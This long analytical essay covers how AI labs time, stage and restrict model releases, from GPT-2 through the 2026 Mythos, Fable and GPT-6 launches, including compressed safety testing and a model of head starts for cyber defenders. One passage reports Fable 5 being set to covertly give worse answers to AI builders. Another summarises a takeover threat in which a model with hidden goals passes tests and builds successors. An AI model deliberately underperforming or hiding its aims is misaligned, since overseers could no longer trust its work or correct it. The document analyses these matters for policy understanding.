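Deep News' *AI Programming Battle Ignites as OpenAI and Anthropic Simultaneously Launch New Models* states that OpenAI timed its launch to coincide precisely with Anthropic's. Neither company has confirmed this. Both launched at ten in the morning, but that is weak evidence of deliberate timing because it is a natural hour for a Californian company's announcement. Launching on the same day is more suspicious. OpenAI could have learned of Anthropic's plans from journalists or from customers who were trying both companies' models before launch.

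The two launches may also have fallen in the same week without either lab reacting to the other. Both labs had bought advertisements for the Super Bowl on Sunday, February 8, and each probably wanted its newest model on sale by then. OpenAI's advertisement was for Codex, the coding product that GPT-5.3-Codex runs in. But relations between the labs were bad enough that one could plausibly have timed its launch to spoil the other's. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had called Anthropic's advertisements "clearly dishonest".

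Anthropic's 15-minute head start may have mattered for publicity, though it can't have won many customers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) notes that Anthropic was comparing its model with GPT-5.2 just as OpenAI launched a newer one. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, Opus 4.6 scored 65.4 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3 percent. If Anthropic had launched second, journalists would have asked why its tables left out the higher score. This could explain why Anthropic went first, although nobody at the company has said so.

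OpenAI probably didn't win many users by matching the date. Interconnects judged the two models very close but found Opus 4.6 easier to use. In *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, thezvi thought that Anthropic had extended its lead for everything except coding, because customers could use GPT-5.3-Codex only inside Codex. OpenAI did keep Anthropic from having the day's news to itself, and most reports put both models in the same headline.

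The company was also still working out how to release the model safely. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reports that paying ChatGPT users got the model immediately for ordinary programming. But OpenAI restricted high-risk security work to vetted professionals and held back full API access, which would let other companies' software call the model automatically and in bulk.

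OpenAI did much the same in April, releasing GPT-5.5 to paying subscribers a week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16. OpenAI planned to offer API access after adding more cybersecurity safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Axios also reports that OpenAI executives had called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call" and that the company had changed its strategy to focus on business customers.

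That explains why OpenAI was in a hurry that spring, but not why it chose April 23. Some Nvidia employees and the Bank of New York had been testing GPT-5.5 for several weeks, so the model already worked before Opus 4.7 came out. At most, Opus 4.7 influenced the date of a launch that was already coming. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 only six weeks before, and its president, Greg Brockman, admitted to Goldman that people were probably finding it hard to tell so many releases apart. At that pace, most launches will closely follow a rival's even if the labs don't intend it.

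### An answer to GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and a sister model, Mythos 5.1. OpenAI said the same day that its next model, Astra, would follow soon, with the most advanced cybersecurity functions open only to a small group of testers. *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先* (2026), from the Chinese business news service 第一财经 (Yicai), describes both announcements. OpenAI's announcement gave customers about to commit to Fable 5.1 a reason to wait, and GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, on September 3.

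Altman also said that Astra had finished training some time earlier, and that OpenAI had slowed down later models where necessary to leave time for safety work. If so, OpenAI already had a trained but unreleased model when Anthropic launched. It could have been waiting for its safeguards to be ready, for Anthropic to launch, or for both, and outsiders can't tell which from the sequence of events.

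Businesses adopted Astra quickly and were soon spending more on it than on Fable. On September 18, Reuters cited three unnamed sources as saying that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. The Straits Times ran the story as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Anthropic declined to comment. Amodei had published his first essay on pacing six days before the report.

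The sources described more than one motive. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and some potential investors had begun to wonder whether OpenAI would win over its business customers. Others told Reuters that Astra was no great threat, because large companies are slow to change suppliers and the lead would probably change again with the next generation of models. People at Anthropic were also discussing how much to spend on new models when investors wanted profits sooner. One source said the company was still evaluating the next model's safety. Labs are always thinking about their next release, so the report's main contribution is the link to Astra, which is based only on the three sources' accounts.

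Four days later, on September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at a price 20 percent below that of Opus 5, which had come out in July. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (Riley, 2026) reports that minutes later OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper relatives of Astra, at half the price of their predecessors. Sol and Luna are aimed at everyday and high-volume work, so OpenAI was competing mainly on cost.

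Reuters did not name the model that Anthropic was considering, but Opus 5.5 fits the timing best. However, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, calls Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the company's answer to Astra, and those did not appear until November 9. Perhaps Anthropic answered Astra twice, first with a cheaper model that it already had and then with a stronger one.

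Anthropic can't have built Opus 5.5 in response to Astra, which had been out for only 19 days when Opus 5.5 launched. METR and another outside evaluator had tested Opus 5.5 before release. If METR had about three weeks, as it did with GPT-5, its work began around September 1, before Astra was on sale. In mid-September, Anthropic could still choose only the release date, the price and how to present the model.

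This also affects how far the launch conflicted with Amodei's essay, since a lab can pace its development while selling a model it has already trained. But Opus 5.5 was a substantial update. Riley reports that it scored 66.4 percent on a test of long coding tasks, against 55.8 percent for Fable 5.1, which was three weeks old and more than twice as expensive. Rivals deciding whether to believe Anthropic's call for restraint would have seen it release a strong new model ten days later, and they had little else to judge by because they could not see whether its training runs had slowed.

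OpenAI's reply within minutes shows that it had Sol and Luna ready. It may have known Anthropic's launch date, or it may have been waiting to publish at short notice. The Reuters story had given four days' warning that an Anthropic launch was possible.

In at least one of the year's two simultaneous launches, one lab probably matched its timing to the other's. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each launch ten models a year, always between Tuesday and Thursday and within the same four hours of the day. With 156 such days in a year, they would share a launch day by chance 0.64 times a year on average (10 × 10/156), and two shared days would occur in roughly one year in seven. Launches on the same day would fall within half an hour of each other only about a quarter of the time. Two shared days with both pairs that close would occur in fewer than one year in a hundred. These assumptions are rough,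 and the calculation makes chance look less likely than it is because it starts from cases that people noticed for being striking. Neither problem is large enough to change the conclusion.

### Google arrives late, and OpenAI matches a price

Google was under as much pressure as anyone that summer but could do little about it. In May its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that the next major model would come in June, but it never did. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google kept releasing smaller, cheaper models while OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead, and that poor morale at Google DeepMind contributed to the delay.

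Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and promised that it would be "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). At first, only a group of trusted cybersecurity partners could use it. Google said it would widen access after more testing, and was also taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release checks. On October 13, Google released the model to developers, businesses and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post.

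Google claimed that Argon beat GPT-6 Astra on several tests. The launch date is weak evidence that Google was responding to Astra, because Google had wanted to launch a major model months earlier. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes Reuters as saying that Google was trying to regain ground after months of delays and a change of leadership at its AI lab. Google may have announced the model before it was ready. Bloomberg reported on September 30 that some employees found its performance disappointing in internal tests. Google told Bloomberg that this was inaccurate.

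Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. Forlini points to several reasons for Anthropic to want a strong launch then. Its growth had slowed in the third quarter, OpenAI's cheaper coding product was gaining users, and the share sale was approaching. Anthropic might have wanted to launch that month even if OpenAI had released nothing new.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol eight days later. Its prices suggest a response to Anthropic more clearly than its date does. Labs charge by the token, a short piece of text, with one price for what the customer sends and another for what the model writes. These were the main launches by the two companies that autumn:

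| Date (2026) | Model | Dollars per million tokens sent | Dollars per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 50 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 50 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | 2 | 10 |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 40 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models cost the same in early September. Anthropic then cut its price by 20 percent, and Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that OpenAI made the same cut eight days later. OpenAI also lowered its charge for text that a model has recently processed and stored, from $1 to 40 cents per million tokens, but this was still twice Anthropic's price.

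Eight days is too short to train a model but long enough to change a price or update a comparison. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5 percent of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI conceded that Fable's results left out nine tasks in which a substitute model had done some of the work. When Anthropic launched first on February 5, its comparison was out of date within half an hour. Going second in November gave OpenAI a small but real advantage without a long delay, because it could aim at a known price and score.

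Whether OpenAI also moved its launch date is unknown. It had an independent reason to want a new top model by then, because it had abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra over security problems and released nothing in its place. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the models offer better results at lower cost, which a company would say whether or not a rival had just launched.

### What the labs gave up for speed

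Bringing a launch forward by a week or two, unlike moving it from 10:00 to 9:45, may use up time that the lab had set aside for testing. Several OpenAI employees say this has happened.

The first detailed claims concerned GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the May launch date, and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to check their results. According to the Journal's sources, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasiveness. But the assessment OpenAI published in August rated the model a medium risk for persuasion, a level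 at which its rules allowed release.

In April 2025, shortly before o3 came out, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its own staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in its newest models. The paper cited eight people familiar with the process, who blamed competition. Some testers of o3 expected to have less than a week, whereas GPT-4 was tested for six months in 2022 and 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

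OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, largely by automating it, and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is partly convincing. A computer can run tests in hours that once took people weeks, so a shorter test isn't necessarily a worse one. But automation helps more with dangers that testers already know how to look for than with those that take someone two months of experimenting to discover. METR, which tested o3 before its release, said publicly that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with only simple tools.

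We can't tell from this how much testing OpenAI would have done without rivals. GPT-4's six months may be a misleading standard, because OpenAI had less experience then and spent part of the time turning the model into a product. Still, eight sources are a lot, and OpenAI accepted in its reply that its tests had become shorter, though it denied that they had become worse. The December 2025 case shows that even a small change of date could matter. If OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward by two weeks, that is two-thirds as long as METR had with GPT-5. However, Garner says employees asked for time to improve the model, and doesn't mention safety tests.

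A lab can also speed up a launch by delaying other products. Altman's code red moved people off advertising and agents, which delayed revenue but probably endangered nobody. A lab may also be able to speed up without giving up much. OpenAI said that its staff had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's own training and analyse its test results, and Altman said this got the model out much faster. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1, yet Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that Anthropic put Opus 5.5 through about 2,000 test scenarios. A short gap between two launches doesn't show that the second was rushed, since a lab can develop both models at once.

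In 2026 labs have increasingly kept their launch dates by limiting what they release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and Astra, and Google with Argon. Anthropic sends most cybersecurity requests made to Opus 5.5 to an older, weaker model. A lab that limits a release can get news coverage on the same day as its rival while its safety staff keep working on the riskiest uses. But customers who have read about the model will want all of it, so the lab may then face commercial pressure to release the rest.

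## Models held back or released in stages, and how rivals responded

OpenAI first held back a language model in 2019, before it had a product to sell. Since then, labs have withheld or restricted models for periods of a few days to almost two years, usually citing safety. Their rivals have usually kept releasing their own models in the meantime.

### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects, but OpenAI published only a small version, about 8 percent of the full size. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it worried that people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It admitted that some researchers could build their own copy, but thought that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first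 and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

OpenAI had not set a date for a full release. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI changed its policy in May to a "staged release" and began publishing larger versions in steps while selected researchers studied the full model. Model size is usually measured in parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Month (2019) | Largest version OpenAI had published | What others had done by then |
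|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a similar model, Grover, and kept back its largest versions |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters |
| November | 1.5 billion | Two students had published a full-size copy, and other organisations had released larger models |

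Some of these groups followed OpenAI's example. The software company Hugging Face withheld a large model built on GPT-2, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a full-size copy in June but then decided not to publish it. He later admitted in *Addendum* that his copy performed significantly worse than the original, so not every replication was a substitute. In August OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

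But a single team could end the restriction, and soon after OpenAI's August release, two master's students at Brown University did so by publishing a full-size copy that scored about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and note that neither student had worked on language models before. The students adapted their code from Grover, so they had help from a group that was holding back its own largest models. They argued that anyone determined to misuse such a model could build one, and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text.

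Withholding the training data also encouraged the students to collect their own version, which people were downloading over a million times a month by early 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Facebook used the collection to train a model called RoBERTa. OpenAI then built its detector for GPT-2 text on RoBERTa, and so benefited from the students' substitute for the data it had withheld.

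OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, 264 days after announcing it. By then the delay no longer kept anything from the public, but OpenAI had kept to its schedule to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which might mean that the delay helped people prepare or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave the August version.

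The delay did not slow research, and OpenAI had not expected it to. NVIDIA trained a model five times as large within six months of the announcement. OpenAI had published a technical paper with the small model, so its rivals knew that the method worked and roughly how to copy it.

A leak can end a staged release even sooner than a replication can. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted computers in 2022, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on releasing GPT-2, thinks serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

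### LaMDA and the first Claude

Google announced its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021. It let some people try limited demonstrations from August 2022, but did not open a chatbot built on LaMDA to the public until it released Bard, 22 months after the announcement. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that two of LaMDA's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed Google to let outsiders use it. Executives refused because the system did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness.

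Google also had business reasons to be careful. In December 2022 CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told employees that false answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. A chatbot might also have taken visitors from Google's search engine. Google's search profits fit the exception in Dutta and colleagues' timing model, in which an established firm earns enough from its old product to let a newcomer go first.

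De Freitas and Shazeer, who had helped build LaMDA, did not share Google's caution. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. A lab can keep an unreleased model's weights secret and still lose the people who know how to build one. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google then rushed to announce Bard.

Anthropic's delay was shorter. In a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to set off a race. He thought that Anthropic could arguably have taken ChatGPT's place, and that giving up that chance had "real commercial consequences".

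Claude opened to business customers on March 14, 2023. Counting back six months suggests that Anthropic could have launched it in mid-September 2022, about 11 weeks before ChatGPT. The last three and a half months of the delay came after ChatGPT had already set off the race, so fear of starting one can't explain them. Anthropic must still have had doubts about safety or needed time to turn the model into a product.

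The delay did not prevent a race. OpenAI apparently rushed out ChatGPT because it feared a launch that Anthropic had already postponed, so Anthropic's silence about the delay may have contributed. Still, a September launch by Anthropic would probably have started the race even sooner. If so, the decision to wait delayed it by a couple of months but put Anthropic at a great disadvantage. The main evidence for that disadvantage is Amodei's account, which he gave as an example of his company's commitment to its mission.

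### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic was much more open about Claude Mythos Preview. It saw during training that the model was likely to be very capable, and for the first time it spent 24 hours checking an early version for dangerous behaviour before letting employees use it widely. A data leak revealed the model's existence in March 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), which gave rivals some warning before the official announcement on April 7.

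On that day Anthropic published a report of more than 240 pages on the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first time the company had published such a report for a model it was not selling generally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision to hold the model back largely to its hacking skills, which worked even against major operating systems and web browsers. These skills could help defenders fix software or help attackers break into it.

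According to a footnote, Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to withhold the model. The company still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. Withholding the model was therefore voluntary, and Anthropic could reverse the decision at any time.

Anthropic gave partners access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as well as more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The company offered free use of the model worth up to $100 million and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. The contracts allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity.

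Google was also a launch partner, even though it competes with Anthropic, so Anthropic's main aim was probably not to hide the model from rivals. The contracts may have kept Google from using Mythos Preview in its AI research, but Google's security staff could still see how good the model was.

There is good evidence that the danger was real. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Landolt and colleagues. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in later tests the model took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows.

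Safety may not have been the only reason for the limited release. Anthropic charged partners two and a half times as much for Mythos Preview as it later charged for the public version. The higher price may mean the model was expensive to run, in which case Anthropic might have struggled to serve everyone anyway. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, mentions sceptics who thought Anthropic was trying to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology. Anthropic could have had both motives and still sincerely feared misuse.

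### OpenAI's answer

A week later, on April 14, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to selected security companies and researchers. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes the release as a direct response to Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) says envy of Anthropic might explain the release, but also says a more cautious way of releasing dangerous models is taking shape.

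OpenAI had run its access programme since February, so Mythos did not prompt the programme itself, but the timing of the expansion suggests that it may have been a response to Mythos. OpenAI presented the expansion as a contrast to Anthropic's approach. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company promised access to thousands of individual defenders and objected to any central authority deciding who may defend themselves.

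The two companies were also restricting different kinds of models. Anthropic was withholding its most capable model, while OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4 and was restricting only a variant that refused fewer requests from security professionals. OpenAI considered its safeguards good enough for wide release of its current models, and expected similar safeguards to be enough for the more powerful models it would soon launch.

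OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying subscribers on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models and found that both had improved faster than earlier trends predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Only Mythos Preview completed a second simulation, in three of ten attempts.

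With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference on the first simulation, but the result on the second makes it likely that Mythos Preview was better. The gap was small, though. Once AISI removed a limit on how much text the models could process, both solved all six of its longest standalone tasks, each of which would take human experts at least eight hours.

OpenAI withheld some of GPT-5.5's hacking capabilities from the public. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which the ordinary version refuses to write an attack on a known flaw, while the version for approved defenders writes it. On May 7 OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses even fewer requests, for a smaller group protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained this model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

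Within a month of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI was selling a comparable model to the public while restricting certain uses of it. Anthropic's own customers could not buy a similar model from it until June.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On June 9, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. They are the same model with different safeguards. When a user asks Fable 5 for help with something risky in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an automatic filter usually hands the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. According to Anthropic's early figures, at least 95 percent of sessions involved no such handoff.

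Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in these safeguards. This fits Anthropic's position in April that wider access to such models depended on better protection. But the company also had commercial reasons to hurry. It had filed for its share sale just over a week before, and GPT-5.5 had been on the market for 47 days. Penn acknowledged that the filters would block some harmless requests at first and said Anthropic planned to improve them after launch, because it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could.

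Anthropic released Fable 5 in much the same way that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. It could have arrived at this approach independently, since filters are an obvious way to sell a model that is dangerous only in some uses. The companies had disagreed in April about whether existing safeguards were enough, but by June that disagreement no longer affected whether the public could buy their best models.

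Anthropic originally set Fable 5 to give worse answers to people building advanced AI, including its rivals, without telling them. Researchers were furious, and Anthropic soon changed the model so that it either refuses these requests openly or hands them to a weaker model. Fable 5 also blocks distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic can defend both restrictions on safety grounds because they make it harder for others to build dangerous models, but they also protect its lead. The Batch objected that customers should be free to use a product to build competing ones.

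Anthropic has continued to release a public model alongside a restricted one. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported this arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic repeated it with version 5.2 in November. Its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* still warns that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available carries risks. OpenAI and Google also gave security specialists special or early access to their autumn models. But labs copied the restrictions on users much more than the two-month delay, and the waits became short. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to everyone 13 days after announcing it.

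### Did the announcement slow rivals or spur them on?

Anthropic may have hoped that rivals would also hold back their strongest models, but OpenAI did not. In a post on April 14, OpenAI in effect argued that such delays were unnecessary, and it began selling GPT-5.5 nine days later. Some customers had already been testing the model for several weeks, so cancelling the launch would have been expensive.

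For the same reason, the announcement can't have caused OpenAI to build GPT-5.5. OpenAI also learned little from it about what was possible, since it already had a model that came close to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. Anthropic had not disclosed the training methods that would have helped a rival catch up. The announcement may have been more useful to labs further behind, which learned that a large jump in hacking ability was achievable and could use the published scores as a target.

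Any effect of the April 7 announcement on rivals' research would show up in models they began training after that date. It would be hard to attribute any one training run to the announcement, because by the autumn of 2026 labs had many other reasons to hurry. Anthropic's models had kept improving, and business customers were switching suppliers.

The clearest effect was on how rivals described and packaged their models. OpenAI's customers could ask why Anthropic considered a model too dangerous to sell when OpenAI was selling a similar one. With a programme for vetted defenders, OpenAI could answer that question and also compete for the security companies that Anthropic had left out of Project Glasswing.

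Publicity had one advantage over the silence of 2022, since nobody could mistake Anthropic's restraint for an imminent launch. A rival afraid of losing customers to Mythos Preview could test its own model for longer. Nothing OpenAI published suggests that it extended its testing.

### A head start for defenders

A delay might be worthwhile even if rivals do not wait, because of what defenders can do with the time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt and colleagues, July 2026) models a lab that chooses how many weeks to give a new AI model only to defenders before releasing it to everyone. Until the general release, attackers have to use the previous generation.

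Defenders then race to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. A defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually over about nine weeks. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. Attackers can also study a released patch to work out where the flaw was.

Each step has a certain chance of success every week, which depends on the AI model. With Claude Opus 4.6, for example, an attacker who has found a flaw has a 14 percent chance per week of producing a working exploit. With Mythos Preview the chance is 26 percent. If the chance per week is *p*, the step takes 1/*p* weeks on average, so these averages can be added up for each side. For a single flaw, and leaving out attacks based on the patch, the estimates give these times:

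| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Everybody | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

The paper's main result is that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, but gain little when everyone's model improves. Giving Mythos Preview to both sides makes both faster but helps attackers more, while giving it only to defenders shifts the advantage to them. As the shared model advances from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 per week. If only defenders have Mythos Preview, it falls to 0.26.

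The lab subtracts what it loses by delaying from the benefit to defenders. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, its best choice is to give defenders a 24-week head start. Landolt and colleagues see Project Glasswing as a real example of this strategy. Keeping the model from everybody would be worse because defenders would lose its help too.

Anthropic waited only nine weeks before it released Fable 5, much less than the 24 weeks the model finds best with two flaws. The gap is smaller with one flaw, because the best window is then 12 weeks, and nine is at the lower end of the plausible range. The model also overstates what attackers gain from the release, because it cannot represent safeguards. Fable 5's filters send most hacking requests to an older AI model, and if they work well, defenders still have much of their head start.

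The 24 weeks also depends on how much the lab loses by delaying. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on this, so they chose a value in the range where the best choice is neither to release immediately nor to wait as long as possible. A fully exposed flaw does 1 unit of damage for each week that an attacker exploits it, and the lab loses 0.05 units for each week of delay. Over a 24-week wait, the lab therefore loses 1.2 units and defenders avoid losing 3.48. A lab that lost more revenue by waiting, or cared less about other people's losses, would choose a shorter wait.

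The success rates are also estimates. Landolt and colleagues got them by asking GPT-5.1 to play five kinds of security expert and judge each model from its test results. When they varied the rates to allow for disagreement among these simulated experts, a head start for defenders remained the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of cases. The general strategy is therefore more credible than the exact number of weeks.

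The model includes only one lab, which is its greatest weakness for judging Anthropic's decision. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks into Anthropic's nine-week delay. If attackers could have used GPT-5.5 freely, defenders would have lost most of their advantage, while the delay would have continued to hurt Anthropic. OpenAI's safeguards probably prevented some of this. A lab that wants to give defenders a head start of several months therefore needs its rivals either to wait too or to have safeguards that work.

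### Leading the rankings with a restricted model

A lab can restrict a model and still gain prestige from it. On October 28, 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index of model intelligence (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*), although only selected users had access to the model. Carbon scored nine points higher than Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had opened to everyone two weeks earlier.

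For Google, this had most of the benefits of a preannouncement and fewer of the drawbacks. Customers choosing a supplier could see, without relying on the company's word, that Google had an excellent model on the way. Google also avoided the expense of serving everyone. But most of those customers could not buy the model yet, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only 12 days later.

Such rankings weaken the commercial argument against staged release, because a lab loses less by restricting access if its model still gets headlines and impresses investors. The rankings could also tempt a lab to show off a model that is not ready, or is too expensive to sell, and to describe the restriction as caution.

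### Has any lab delayed a finished model to counter a rival?

In all these cases the labs gave safety or their reputation as a reason for waiting. In a purely strategic delay, a lab would instead hold back a model because of what a rival had done or was about to do, even though the model worked and the lab considered it safe and had enough chips to run it.

Many delays fail this test because the model was not good enough. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed its largest Llama model, Behemoth, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Others fail it because the company lacked chips. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it first offered the model only to its highest-paying subscribers because, Altman said, it had run out of processors.

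OpenAI delayed its 2025 open-weight model twice. In March, Altman promised to release it within months. In June, he put it off until later in the summer, saying that his researchers had done something unexpected and that the result would be worth the wait. On July 11, he postponed it again for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI released the model on August 5.

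On the day of the second postponement, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a very strong open-weight model. OpenAI might have seen that its own model would compare poorly and decided to improve it first. OpenAI released its own model 25 days later, which would have been enough time for some further training but not for a new model. Altman's explanation in June also suggests that OpenAI was still working on quality.

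A chip shortage is unlikely to explain the delay, because users can run an open-weight model on their own machines. Safety testing is a better explanation. When OpenAI released the model, it also published a study in which its researchers had trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what others might do with the weights. A lab might need a few more weeks for such work. OpenAI may have planned the study long before July, so the study does not rule out a second motive. But the only evidence that Kimi K2 influenced the delay is that the two events fell on the same day.

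OpenAI had evidently finished training GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna before the Anthropic launches that preceded their release, so it may have been waiting for Anthropic. But that wait may have lasted only a few days or hours, and unfinished safety work could also explain the delay.

None of these cases clearly shows a lab delaying a finished model to counter a rival. The earlier calculations suggest why such delays might be rare. When models go out of date within a few months, a lab that waits a long time loses more than it is likely to gain by releasing second. But a lab that did this would have good reason to hide it, since "more safety testing" sounds better to customers and regulators than "waiting for a competitor". Internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit would be better evidence than release dates.

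## The development pauses of 2026 and what they cost

A lab that withholds a finished model can still use it to build the next one, as Anthropic could with Mythos Preview. A pause in development, by contrast, can delay later models too. OpenAI paused parts of its training twice in the second half of 2026, and Anthropic delayed the start of its next pretraining run.

### What a delayed release leaves untouched

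The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, worries about a cycle in which AI models do the research that produces their successors. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay published on one of its blogs in the summer of 2026, argues that a safety test before release comes too late in this cycle. If a lab lets a model with subtly wrong goals run its research, the model can build a stronger successor with the same goals, and that successor can build another, all before the public sees any of them. A model strong enough to take control may also hide its aims well enough to pass the test, and competition will push the lab to release it anyway.

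Delaying only the public release also widens the gap between the models a lab has and the models outsiders know about. Governments and the public get less time to react, outside safety researchers can't study the strongest models, and only a small group of people can use them. Sharing a model with selected partners, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing, only partly solves these problems.

The essay acknowledges several arguments for delaying a release. A delay probably reduces misuse for some weeks or months, and it might be a first step towards slowing development. Public release also helps other developers, who can use the model in their own research or train on its answers. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, though a lab can limit it by blocking such uses, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5. The essay tentatively advises a lab not to delay public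 release unless it also slows development and its own use of the model.

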